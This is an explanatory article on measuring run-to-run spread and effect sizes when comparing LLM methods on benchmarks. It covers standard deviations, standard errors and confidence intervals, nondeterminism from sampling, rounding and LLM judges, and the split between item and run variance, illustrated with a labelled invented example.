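# Run-to-run spread and effect sizes in benchmark comparisons of LLM methods

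## What is compared when two LLM methods are run on a benchmark?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for grading the answers, used to measure what an AI system can do. Many claims of progress in large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, are based on benchmark comparisons. Researchers change a model's instructions, tools or training, run the old and new versions on the same questions, and report that the new one scores higher.

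Each method's score depends partly on chance. The same model will usually score a little differently if it answers the same questions again, so a small gain may be due to chance alone. The statistics for handling this are old and mostly simple, but LLM research has been slow to use them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes an industry habit of printing the highest score in bold without necessarily testing whether its lead exceeds the noise. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a conference blog post, criticizes evaluators for often treating LLMs as deterministic when their outputs vary.

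### Items, methods and runs

Each question or task in a benchmark is an item. Some items can be graded by comparing the answer with a key, but others need a more complex grader. For example, SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark described in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, consists of real problem reports from Python projects. Its grader runs the project's own tests, and a solution passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking tests that already passed.

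A method is whatever the experimenter varies, such as a prompt (the instructions given with each item), a training recipe, or an agent design (the software that lets a model use tools over many steps). Anthropic points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating this software and the model together, so a higher score does not necessarily mean a better model.

A run is one complete pass of a method over all the items. Runs differ partly because an LLM picks its words by lottery. At each step the model gives every candidate token (a word or part of one) a number $z_i$, and the software turns these numbers into probabilities:

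$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

The software then draws one token at random. Raising the temperature, $\tau$, makes the token probabilities more even, while lowering it favours the most likely token. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely token. The draws come from a random number generator, which is started with a number called the seed. A run with a new seed gives another random sample from the same experiment. Even at temperature zero, outputs can vary for reasons unrelated to sampling.

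Temperature is part of the method being compared. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) writes the chance of solving a question in one attempt as a function of temperature, $P(\tau)$, and there is no reason to expect that function to be flat. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise in the scores, since this can change the quantity being measured. In Miller's example, a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between one third and one across a set of true/false items. At temperature 1, its average score is 67%. At temperature 0, the noise disappears because the model always gives its more probable answer, so it gets every item with a chance above one half right and every other item wrong. Three quarters of the items are above one half, so the score rises to 75%.

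Running a training recipe again can mean testing the same trained model a second time, or training a new model from a new seed and testing that one. The University of Edinburgh's *Error bars*, a note for machine-learning students, warns that the uncertainty in one fitted model's test score does not show whether the training method would work as well next time. Someone who wants to adopt the recipe needs to know how much retrained models differ, which repeated tests of one trained model do not measure.

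### From item scores to one number

The simplest rule gives an item 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, then averages over items. For a model that samples its answers, this average estimates pass@1: the probability that a single attempt at an item succeeds, averaged over items. With $n$ items, $K$ attempts at each, and $s_{ik}=1$ when attempt $k$ at item $i$ succeeds,

$$\text{pass@1} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}s_{ik}.$$

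The "1" in pass@1 means that the metric estimates the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The estimate itself can be based on many more attempts. *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) averages five answers per question. *QuestA* (2025), which presents a training recipe, typically averages 32, at a temperature of 0.7. Thirty-two attempts at every item amount to 32 runs, but readers can't tell how much those runs differed if a paper reports only the grand mean.

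There are other rules for combining attempts. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns that the choice of rule affects what an evaluation measures. If an agent solves an item 75% of the time and gets three independent attempts, its expected average is 75%. Its chance of at least one success, known as pass@3, is 98%, while its chance of at least two is 84% and its chance of three is 42%. The agent is equally good in all four cases, so the scores of two methods are comparable only if they use the same rule.

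### A worked example

In this invented data set, two methods, A and B, are each run five times on the same 100 items, so one percentage point is one item.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 70 | 72 | 69 | 71 | 73 | 71 | 1.58 |
| Method B | 73 | 75 | 72 | 76 | 74 | 74 | 1.58 |

Write $x_r$ for the score of run $r$ and $R$ for the number of runs. The mean and the standard deviation (SD) are

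$$\bar{x}=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}x_r, \qquad \text{SD}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{R-1}\sum_{r=1}^{R}(x_r-\bar{x})^2}.$$

Method A's scores lie −1, 1, −2, 0 and 2 points from their mean. The squares of these deviations add up to 10, and dividing by 4 gives a variance of 2.5. Its square root, 1.58 points, is the standard deviation (SD), which is how far a single run typically falls from the mean. Dividing by $R-1$ instead of $R$ removes a bias in the estimated variance. The choice makes little difference in a large sample, but here dividing by 5 would give an SD of 1.41. According to the University of Edinburgh note, NumPy, a widely used Python library, divides by the full count unless the user sets an option.

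The standard error (SE) of the mean measures something else, namely how far the average of five runs would typically move if somebody repeated all five:

$$\text{SE}=\frac{\text{SD}}{\sqrt{R}}=\frac{1.58}{\sqrt{5}}=0.71.$$

More runs shrink the SE but not the SD, because they don't make the method's scores any less variable. With 20 runs of method A, the SD would probably stay near 1.58, while the SE would drop to about 0.35.

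Method B leads by 3 points. As the two sets of runs are independent, their squared standard errors add:

$$\text{SE}_{B-A}=\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2+\text{SE}_B^2}=\sqrt{0.5+0.5}=1.0.$$

A confidence interval turns an SE into a range. The usual 95% interval is the estimate ± 1.96 × SE, which here puts the difference between 1.0 and 5.0 points. The 1.96 suits large samples, where the SD is known well. The SD estimate from five runs is imprecise, and the standard remedy, which assumes roughly bell-shaped run scores, is a larger multiplier from Student's t distribution: 2.78 for the mean of five runs and 2.31 for the difference between two such means. The interval for the difference then becomes 0.7 to 5.3 points. The "95%" means that if many people repeated the experiment and computed an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference.

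### What "±" can stand for

Suppose a paper reports 71 ± x for method A and 74 ± y for method B without explaining what the ± means. There are at least five ways to calculate x and y from the same data.

| Meaning of "±" | Method A | Method B | Do the bars overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD of the run scores | 71 ± 1.6 | 74 ± 1.6 | Yes |
| SE of the mean over runs | 71 ± 0.7 | 74 ± 0.7 | No |
| 95% interval over runs, multiplier 1.96 | 71 ± 1.4 | 74 ± 1.4 | No |
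| 95% interval over runs, multiplier 2.78 | 71 ± 2.0 | 74 ± 2.0 | Yes |
| SE over items, from a single run | 71 ± 4.5 | 74 ± 4.4 | Yes |

The last row uses a formula Miller gives for right-or-wrong items, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the share of correct answers. The formula treats the 100 items as a sample from a larger pool, so this row reflects a different source of uncertainty from the other rows.

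The rows all use the same data, but a reader who judges by whether the bars overlap would reach different conclusions depending on the row. According to the University of Edinburgh note, it is common but usually wrong to conclude from overlapping bars that you can't tell which model is better. In the fourth row, for example, the bars overlap, but the 95% interval for the difference, calculated with the same cautious kind of multiplier, excludes zero.

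Medical research has long had the same confusion. Habibzadeh (2025), in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, reports that clinical articles mostly give the SD and basic-science papers the SE, both as measures of how dispersed the data are. The SD does measure dispersion, but the SE measures the precision of the mean, and its small size can make erratic results look steady. According to *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics*, the range of one SE either side of the mean is a 68% confidence interval in large samples but only a 58% interval with three values. With five values, as here, it is a 63% interval.

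AI developers also report error bars without making clear what they represent. Arawjo, in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, found that Scale AI printed means with an unlabelled "±", and that Anthropic described some error bars as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, and it can produce a standard error or an interval at any level, so this description does not identify which one is shown. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2026) tells authors to make clear whether an error bar is an SD or an SE and which source of variability it captures. Stating the source matters at least as much, judging by the difference between 0.7 and 4.5 in the table.

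### Three questions about a 3-point gap

The spread between runs helps show whether the gap would recur on these items. B's lead is three times its standard error, so B would very probably come out ahead again if somebody repeated all ten runs, though its lead might be 1 point or 5. If each team had made only one run, the published result could have been anything from A ahead by 1 point (73 against 72) to B ahead by 7 (76 against 69).

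Repeated runs on the same 100 items cannot show whether B's lead would hold on new items of the same kind. A thousand more runs would shrink the run-based standard error almost to zero, but B's lead might still come from a few questions that happen to suit it. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. NIST notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Papers that report a single accuracy figure often leave unclear which one it is, and a reader choosing a method for future work will usually want generalized accuracy.

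*Is the difference large enough to matter?* Statistics can answer this only in part. Solving three more items in a hundred may be worth a great deal if each is a bug that an engineer would otherwise spend a day on, but very little if method B costs ten times as much to run. Standardised measures such as Cohen's d, which divides a difference by a standard deviation, put gaps on a common scale but don't show whether they matter in practice. According to the University of Edinburgh note, when performance is close, it may be better to pick the model that is easier to maintain or takes less computer time.

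### An earlier warning from reinforcement learning

Before LLMs became the main object of study, machine-learning researchers had already found that a result may not recur when an experiment is rerun. One example comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained one algorithm, TRPO, ten times to control HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, changing only the seed. They then split the ten runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves in each group, which plot reward against training time. The two average curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test on them gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016.

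A paper comparing "algorithm 1" with "algorithm 2" on those curves would have announced a clear winner. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) notes that every deep reinforcement learning paper in Henderson and colleagues' review used five seeds or fewer, so five was not unusually few. Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, so one striking split shows that five seeds can mislead, but not how often they do. The experiment also retrained the program from scratch each time, so it is a better guide to comparisons of LLM training recipes than to comparisons of prompts on a finished model.

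Henderson and colleagues found that the code also affected results. Three implementations of TRPO, with the same network sizes and five seeds each, reached average final rewards of 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah, so the algorithm's name was not enough to specify the method. At least some later work has been more careful about seeds. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which cites the 2017 experiment, uses 30 seeds for every combination of method and environment.

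## Why does the same method score differently from run to run, and by how much?

When a model samples its answers, it has some probability of getting each item right. It chooses each token based on the ones before it, so a different draw early in a long answer can lead to a different line of reasoning and a different final answer. Each run records only one outcome per item, so the score can change from run to run. Most of this variation comes from items the model gets right only some of the time, since its results on the rest are almost always the same.

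### How much spread can chance produce?

Suppose a method solves item $i$ with probability $p_i$. The item's score of 0 or 1 then has a variance of $p_i(1-p_i)$. This is zero for an item the method always or never solves, and it peaks at 0.25 when the odds are even. If luck on one item has no bearing on luck on the others, the variances add up, and the SD of a run score over $n$ items is

$$\text{SD}_{\text{run}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i(1-p_i)}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

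where $p$ is the average of the $p_i$. The two sides are equal only if every item has the same chance of success. Differences in difficulty pull the SD below this ceiling. Miller's standard error for right-or-wrong items has the same form, but here the expression limits how much a score can vary on a fixed set of items.

| Number of items | Ceiling at an average of 50% | At 20% or 80% | At 10% or 90% |
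|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.1 points | 7.3 | 5.5 |
| 40 | 7.9 | 6.3 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.3 |

Method A in the invented data set averages 71% on 100 items, so the ceiling on its SD is 4.5 points, but its actual SD is only 1.58. This could happen if, for example, the method solved 66 items every time, never solved 24, and solved each of the other 10 half the time. All the run-to-run noise would then come from those 10 items, which contribute a variance of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5, the figure calculated earlier.

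With this ceiling, a reader can check a published SD using only the average score and the number of items. A value above the ceiling may mean that the researchers made too few runs to estimate the SD well, that the figure is not an SD, or that something raised or lowered the scores on many items together within a run, so their outcomes were not independent.

### Twenty seeds on three mathematics benchmarks

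Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured how the sampling seed affects the scores of nine reasoning models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. They ran each model 20 times on AIME'24 (30 problems) and AMC'23 (40 problems), both drawn from US mathematics competitions, and on MATH500 (500 problems). According to their text, the standard deviation across seeds ranged from 5 to 15 percentage points.

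The upper figure can't be right for independent items, because the SD of the score is at most 9.1 points with 30 items and 7.9 with 40. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the excess, since an SD estimated from twenty runs would rarely exceed 12 points even if the true value were 9.1. A caption in the same paper calls the 15% on AIME'24 "variance", but it may be the gap between the best and worst runs. Twenty values from a normal distribution typically span about 3.7 SDs, so a gap of 15 points would correspond to an SD of about 4.

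The paper's main results table supports that reading. It gives SDs over ten seeds for more than 30 models, and most of the SDs on AIME'24 are between 3 and 7 points. The largest is 8.9, just under the ceiling of 9.1 for that model's average score of 48.3%. On AMC'23, one model averaging 30% has an SD of 9.0, which exceeds its ceiling of 7.2, but ten runs could produce that excess by chance.

Two of the MATH500 entries are harder to explain, because their SDs are 5.5 and 6.5 points where the ceilings are 2.2 and 1.5. Both come from only three runs, which estimate an SD very poorly, but chance would almost never produce an SD more than four times the ceiling, as in the second entry. Either something affected many items at once in one of that entry's runs, such as a fault in extracting the answers, or the entry is wrong.

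The corrected figures still show a lot of noise. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, the starting point for many of the other models, averaged 28.7% on AIME'24 with an SD of 4.8 points. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so two single runs of the model would typically differ by one or two problems, and sometimes by four.

### Why temperature 0 does not remove the variation

Even at temperature 0, which removes random sampling, the output often varies between runs because computers round numbers and the rounding depends on the order of the calculation, which can change.

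In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) use the sum 0.0016 + 0.0027 + 1 to show how rounding can make a result depend on the order of addition. Many LLMs run in BF16, a 16-bit number format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then changes nothing. In FP32, a 32-bit format with much finer steps, both orders give the same result.

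An LLM computes the number $z_i$ for each candidate token from very long sums. Graphics processors (GPUs) split these sums into parts and calculate them in parallel, in a way that depends on the type of GPU and how much work arrives at once. Different splits give very slightly different results. This is usually harmless, but it can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the two answers diverged at that word.

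Yuan and colleagues measured this effect on scores by running four models at temperature 0 under 12 setups, combining two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. (A batch is a group of requests that a GPU processes together.) On AIME'24, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had an SD of 9.15 points across the setups in BF16 and zero in FP32. The length of its answers to the same question had an average SD of about 9,000 tokens in BF16. On MATH500, the SD of its accuracy was only 1.04 points, as expected with 500 items.

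The SD of 9.15 points is about the maximum for 30 items. Taken literally, it would mean that the model had roughly even odds on every problem, which is implausible. But with only 12 setups, the 95% interval for the SD runs from about 6.5 to 15.5 points, so the true value may be well below the maximum. Hochlehnert and colleagues found an SD of 6.3 points for the same model over ten runs with random sampling. The two studies differ in too many ways for a close comparison, but on long chains of reasoning, rounding alone can evidently produce about as much spread as random sampling. The two models in the rounding study that don't write long chains of reasoning had SDs below 2 points on AIME'24.

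Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) note in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that a calculation repeated on a single device typically gives identical results. Yet commercial services can return different answers to the same request at temperature 0. Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, in a 2025 post that Willison quotes on a blog, attributed this to the changing load on the server. The number of other users' requests affects the batch size, which affects the order of addition and therefore the rounding. This looks random to the user, even if the server would repeat the calculation exactly given the same batch. They rejected one popular explanation, that the GPU's parallel parts finish in an unpredictable order, because the steps in which that order would matter are usually absent when an LLM runs.

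Engineers can remove much of this variation at some loss of speed. Yuan and colleagues' LayerCast stores a model in BF16 but calculates in FP32. Cooper and colleagues report that it reduced the share of problems with diverging outputs to below 3.4%, though it slows the model down. The Thinking Machines Lab fix makes results independent of batch size and slows the main calculations by about 20%, but results can still differ between types of GPU. Cooper and colleagues kept the order of addition constant. In their tests, the main calculations matched to the last bit on three types of GPU, and the model ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as with LayerCast.

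Exact repeatability helps with finding bugs and checking someone else's result, but it does not make a single score a better estimate of what the method can do. The near-ties could still have gone either way, and a repeatable system only resolves them the same way each time.

### How small differences grow in agents

An agent acts many times before anyone grades the result, and the model chooses each step based on text that includes the outcomes of earlier actions. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, studied agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They combined three models with two kinds of agent software and two temperature settings, zero and the one recommended for each model. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, which produced 60,000 trajectories, each a complete record of an agent's attempt at a task.

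The table gives their results in percentage points, along with the ceiling for each average score.

| Model and agent software | Recommended temperature: mean | SD | Ceiling | Temperature 0: mean | SD | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 16.4 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 22.3 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 20.4 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
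| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 19.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 63.8 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 35.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

All 12 SDs are below their ceilings, so independent random variation on each task is enough to explain them. They are also consistent with the median SD of 1.2 points on the same benchmark that Bjarnason and colleagues cite from a 2026 paper by Shen and colleagues.

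Temperature 0 did not reduce the spread in any of the six pairs, and the SD was higher in four of them. With only ten runs per combination, these increases could easily be due to chance, but the data don't support relying on a single run at temperature 0. Temperature 0 also lowered the average score for DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent by 11 points.

The gap between the best and worst of ten runs was 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. Such ranges are hard to compare between studies because they grow with the number of runs, so the SD is more useful. If a single run has an SD of 1.5 points, the difference between two runs has an SD of about 2.1. Chance can therefore easily produce an improvement of 2 or 3 points when each method is run only once.

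Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of trajectories token by token to find where runs diverge. With DeepSWE-preview and nano-agent, the median first difference came at token 5 at the recommended temperature and at token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 9 and 32. Removing random sampling thus delayed the divergence, but it still occurred within about the first 1% of the trajectory.

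Two Qwen3-32B runs at temperature 0 show how an early difference in wording can change the result. The task was to add a method to a class in Django, a Python web framework, and the runs were identical for the first 93 tokens. The first run then continued with a plan to "search for" the class, searched a single file whose location it had assumed, and eventually failed because it put the new code in the wrong place. The second continued with a plan to "check" the source code, searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed.

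Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to amplify the variation. That is plausible for a single task, but if outcomes are independent, the SD of a benchmark score on 500 items cannot exceed 2.2 points, however long the tasks are. Early divergence can make more tasks uncertain, which moves the SD toward that ceiling. The three models in the study solved between 16% and 64% of the tasks. For a model that solves 90%, the ceiling on this benchmark is only 1.3 points, unless something affects many tasks together.

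### Tools, environments and failed calls

A model's environment can also change between runs. A tool may respond slowly, a website may change, or a test may time out on a busy machine. Bjarnason and colleagues mention tool execution and timing as possible sources of variation but do not measure them separately. Like most repeated-run studies, theirs reports only the total variation.

The standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. When Cooper and colleagues ran tests past midnight, prompts that should have been identical differed slightly. As a result, outputs that would otherwise have matched differed between GPUs for up to 37.6% of prompts. This looked like a hardware problem until they held the date constant.

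Failed calls raise a similar issue. An evaluator who scores them as wrong answers includes the provider's reliability in the result, and an outage can lower the scores on many items at once. Singh and Vempati (2026), in *HEPTOOLBENCH 1.2*, repeated any call that ended in a quota limit, server error or timeout. They tested models on 28 tasks that involve writing commands and settings for particle-physics software, or interpreting its output.

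Singh and Vempati ran a 28-task benchmark five times on each of ten locally hosted models. Fixed rules grade every answer, so differences between runs come only from the models' outputs. The number of tasks passed had an average SD of 0.94, or 3.4 percentage points, compared with a maximum of 9.4 points if tasks vary independently. In 231 of the 280 combinations of model and task, the outcome was the same in all five runs. The other 49 average about five tasks per model. If each of those had even odds of passing, the SD would be about 1.1 tasks, so independent chance variation on each task explains the observed spread quite well.

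The graders also gave the same answers partial credit, and the average of those marks was more stable, with an SD of only 1.3 points. One wrong field in a long answer lowers partial credit slightly but can turn a pass into a fail. Gemma 4 26B had the largest SD on this measure, at 2.8 points, but it hit its length limit in 20 of 140 responses, which Singh and Vempati caution may have widened its spread.

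### When another model does the grading

Some tasks have no answer key or simple test, so evaluators use a second LLM as a judge. Its verdicts on the same output can also vary.

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) reports 23 runs of LiveMCPBench, a test of how well agents use tools, with the same model and settings. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with an average of 69.4% and an SD of 5.4 points. In every run, the default grading software has an LLM write a new list of criteria for each of the 95 tasks and then has an LLM apply them, so the same behaviour may face stricter criteria in one run than in another.

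If task outcomes are independent and the average success rate is 69%, the SD can be at most 4.7 points, slightly below the observed value. The 95% interval for the SD from 23 runs is about 4.2 to 7.6 points, so uncertainty in the estimate could account for the excess. But the SD would reach 4.7 points only if every task had the same 69% chance of success. The tasks surely differ in difficulty, so independent outcomes would give a smaller SD, and the gap to be explained is larger than the 4.7-point limit implies.

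Even small errors could explain that gap if many tasks within a run share them. With 95 tasks, an average correlation of just 0.003 between outcomes in the same run raises an SD of 4.7 to about 5.4. A judge that was more lenient in some runs than in others would produce such a correlation. But the software writes the criteria separately for each task, so a shift across the whole run needs a common cause, such as an update to a hosted model between runs or a tool that stopped working partway through.

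Vaghasiya and colleagues acknowledge that their 23 runs mix variation from the agent with variation from the judge. Separating the two would require grading the same recorded attempts many times. Until someone does that, the 5.4 points measure the combined variation and cannot show how unreliable the judge is.

Replacing the judge with fixed rules removes the judge's run-to-run noise, but the rules can still be wrong. In another benchmark from the same audit, a user asked for the total cost of the flights that would remain after two cancellations. The agent correctly answered $708. The grading rule required the text "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights, so it marked the answer wrong. It would fail the same answer in every run, so repeating the runs would not reveal the error.

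### Changing the machine or the evaluation software

A team that tries to reproduce a published score usually uses different hardware and often different software. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computer clusters and found that average AIME'24 scores differed by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another. Each average was taken over several seeds, ten by default.

Some of that difference would probably have appeared even if every cluster were equally good. An average of ten runs with an SD of 6 points has a standard error of 1.9, and five such averages typically span more than 4 points. Changing the hardware changes the rounding, which can change each answer even when the seed stays the same, so running on a new cluster is in effect drawing another sample. The results show that scores may not transfer exactly between machines, but they are weak evidence that any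 particular machine gives systematically higher scores.

Evaluation software can have a more lasting effect, because packages differ in how they phrase the prompt and extract the answer. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared lighteval and evalchemy, using three seeds per model. One model scored 26.6% on AIME'24 with both, while another scored 22.2% with lighteval and 17.7% with evalchemy. They describe such differences as generally 1 to 2 points, so this 4.5-point gap is unusual, and with three runs of 30 items it could be mostly noise. If the packages do use different prompts, more runs will not make their scores converge, because they are testing slightly different methods.

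### Training again from a new seed

The sources of variation described so far affect a model that is already trained. Retraining adds another, because a new seed changes the starting values of the parameters being trained and the order of the training examples. This problem was already known from reinforcement learning, and by 2024 *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan et al.) had proposed ways to measure variance in LLM benchmarks.

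In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a version of Qwen3.6 with about 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek. They first compared several recipes using one training run each, then trained one configuration three times with different seeds. On a 1,000-item benchmark at temperature 0, the three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or recipe that they had measured.

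The paper describes this training variation as roughly twice the sampling error from the choice of items, which it gives as ±3.4 points. The ratio depends on the measure of spread, since the range across seeds is 2.3 times the 3.4-point figure and the SD of 4.4 points is only 1.3 times that figure. However, ±3.4 is too wide to be one standard error for 1,000 items and is probably a 95% margin. The standard error would then be about 1.7 points, and the SD across seeds would be about 2.5 times that. With only three runs, the SD is very uncertain (95% interval 2.3 to 27.7 points), though even the lower end is above 1.7.

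An SD of 4.4 is also far above the maximum of about 1.4 points for a simple average over 1,000 independent items. It can be this large because a new training seed changes the model that answers every item, so many outcomes can rise or fall together. In the weak run, the model failed to give its answer in the requested form on 41% of items, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two, and its score on logic problems fell by about 20 points. The language and length of the reasoning barely changed, with all three models reasoning in Greek and typically using 132 to 152 words. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used only one model family in this test, so the size of the effect may not carry over to others.

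The spread between runs can vary widely by task in older, smaller models. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) trained RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.07 points for recognising duplicate questions and 18.22 for RTE, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. (The paper labels this measure "VAR", but its formula gives a standard deviation.) Tasks with smaller training sets tended to have larger spreads, but the correlation was weak (−0.25).

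The RTE result looks like a few failed training runs rather than a wide scatter. Its average accuracy was 69.6%. Two models at about 47% and three at about 84.5% would give this average and SD. Guessing between two possible answers would score roughly 47%. Zhou and colleagues also trained on another benchmark collection's version of RTE, and the average there was 84%, close to the three successful runs in this reconstruction.

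Occasional failures of this kind make the SD a poor guide to what scores to expect. Repeated runs of a finished model tend to give roughly bell-shaped scores. In the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, 11 of the 12 sets of ten runs passed a normality test, although a test on ten runs can detect only large departures from normality. When the training seed varies, a recipe may instead work well most of the time and occasionally fail badly. If a sample of three or five seeds includes no failure, the measured spread will be far too small.

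## Should error bars count variation between runs, between items, or both?

In the invented data set, method B leads method A by 3 points, with a standard error of 1.0 point. That standard error includes run noise, the variation from running both methods again on the same 100 items, but not item noise, the variation that would come from drawing another 100 items of the same kind. Error bars should cover both for any claim that extends beyond the items tested, as most claims about ability do. Including both raises the standard error to about 6 points if an analyst treats the two scores as unrelated, but only to about 1.7 if the analyst compares the methods item by item and nearly the same items are hard for both.

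### Splitting the variance

Suppose someone draws an item at random from a large pool and a method attempts it once. As before, $p_i$ is the method's chance of solving item $i$, but $p$ is now the average over the whole pool. The outcome has variance $p(1-p)$. Writing $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over the pool, so that $p=\mathbb{E}[p_i]$, and then adding and subtracting $\mathbb{E}[p_i^2]$ splits this variance in two:

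$$p(1-p)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[p_i^2]-p^2}_{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}_{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}$$

The variance of scores is the sum of two parts. The first is the variance of the items' success rates, which is large when some items are easy for the method and others are hard. The second is the variance between repeated attempts at the same item, averaged over all items. This split follows from the law of total variance, so it also holds for partial credit and other kinds of scoring.

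Now suppose the method makes $K$ independent runs over $n$ independently drawn items. Averaging $K$ attempts at one item divides the run part by $K$, but does nothing to the item part, because every attempt faces the same item. Averaging over $n$ items then divides both parts by $n$:

$$\text{SE}^2=\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{item}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{K}\right)$$

Method A averages 71%, so its total variance is 0.71 × 0.29 = 0.2059. Its run scores had a variance of 2.5 squared points, which is 0.00025 with scores written as fractions. Multiplying by the 100 items gives 0.025 for variation between runs, which leaves 0.1809 for variation between items. Differences between items make up 88% of the variance, so even an unlimited number of runs would only reduce the standard error of A's score from 4.5 points to 4.3.

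The balance between item and run variance can be very different. In an example from Miller, the items' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so variation between items contributes 1/12 to the variance and variation between runs contributes 1/6. Averaging two runs per item cuts the total variance by a third and averaging four cuts it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

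Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured how variance splits between items and runs on two benchmarks, usually with 64 attempts per question. They report the intraclass correlation, which is the share of total variance that comes from differences between items. On FRAMES, which tests finding and combining facts from several documents, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.71 across models. On GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that often need tools, it ranged from 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest level to 0.77 for GPT-5 on the easiest. Variation between runs therefore made up 23% to 70% of the total, so an evaluator can't assume that a split measured on one benchmark or model holds for another.

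### Does the claim reach beyond these items?

Sometimes the items in the benchmark are the only ones of interest, and error bars should then count only variation between runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the examples of a driving theory test whose questions are published in advance and a list of important unsolved problems. The same holds for a team checking whether an update has broken anything in its test suite, or a reader asking whether a published table would come out the same if the experiment were rerun.

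Most benchmark claims are about an ability, and the items are supposed to be a sample of the questions that test it. Suppose two models answer 100 true/false questions without any randomness, and one gets 50 right and the other 52. Run noise is zero, so the second model will win by two every time on this set. But according to Wang, the number of correct answers would have a standard deviation of 5 from one set of 100 questions to the next, so a lead of 2 is very weak evidence about which model would win on new questions.

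In an intermediate case, a team runs a random subset of a benchmark to save money and wants to estimate the score on the whole benchmark. Sampling $n$ of $N$ items without replacement multiplies the item part of the variance by about $1-n/N$, relative to sampling from an unlimited pool. This factor is about 0.8 for 100 of 500 items and 0.1 for 450 of 500.

Benchmark items aren't drawn at random, and people often object to counting item noise for this reason, but it doesn't justify a narrower error bar. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, tested models on the most recent public problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site. They call treating these problems as a sample from a wider population an idealisation, and also report results for the fixed set. An interval that includes item noise accounts for luck in drawing similar items, but not for a benchmark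 that resembles the real work badly. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, note that extra attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. The true uncertainty about wider ability is therefore probably larger than the interval.

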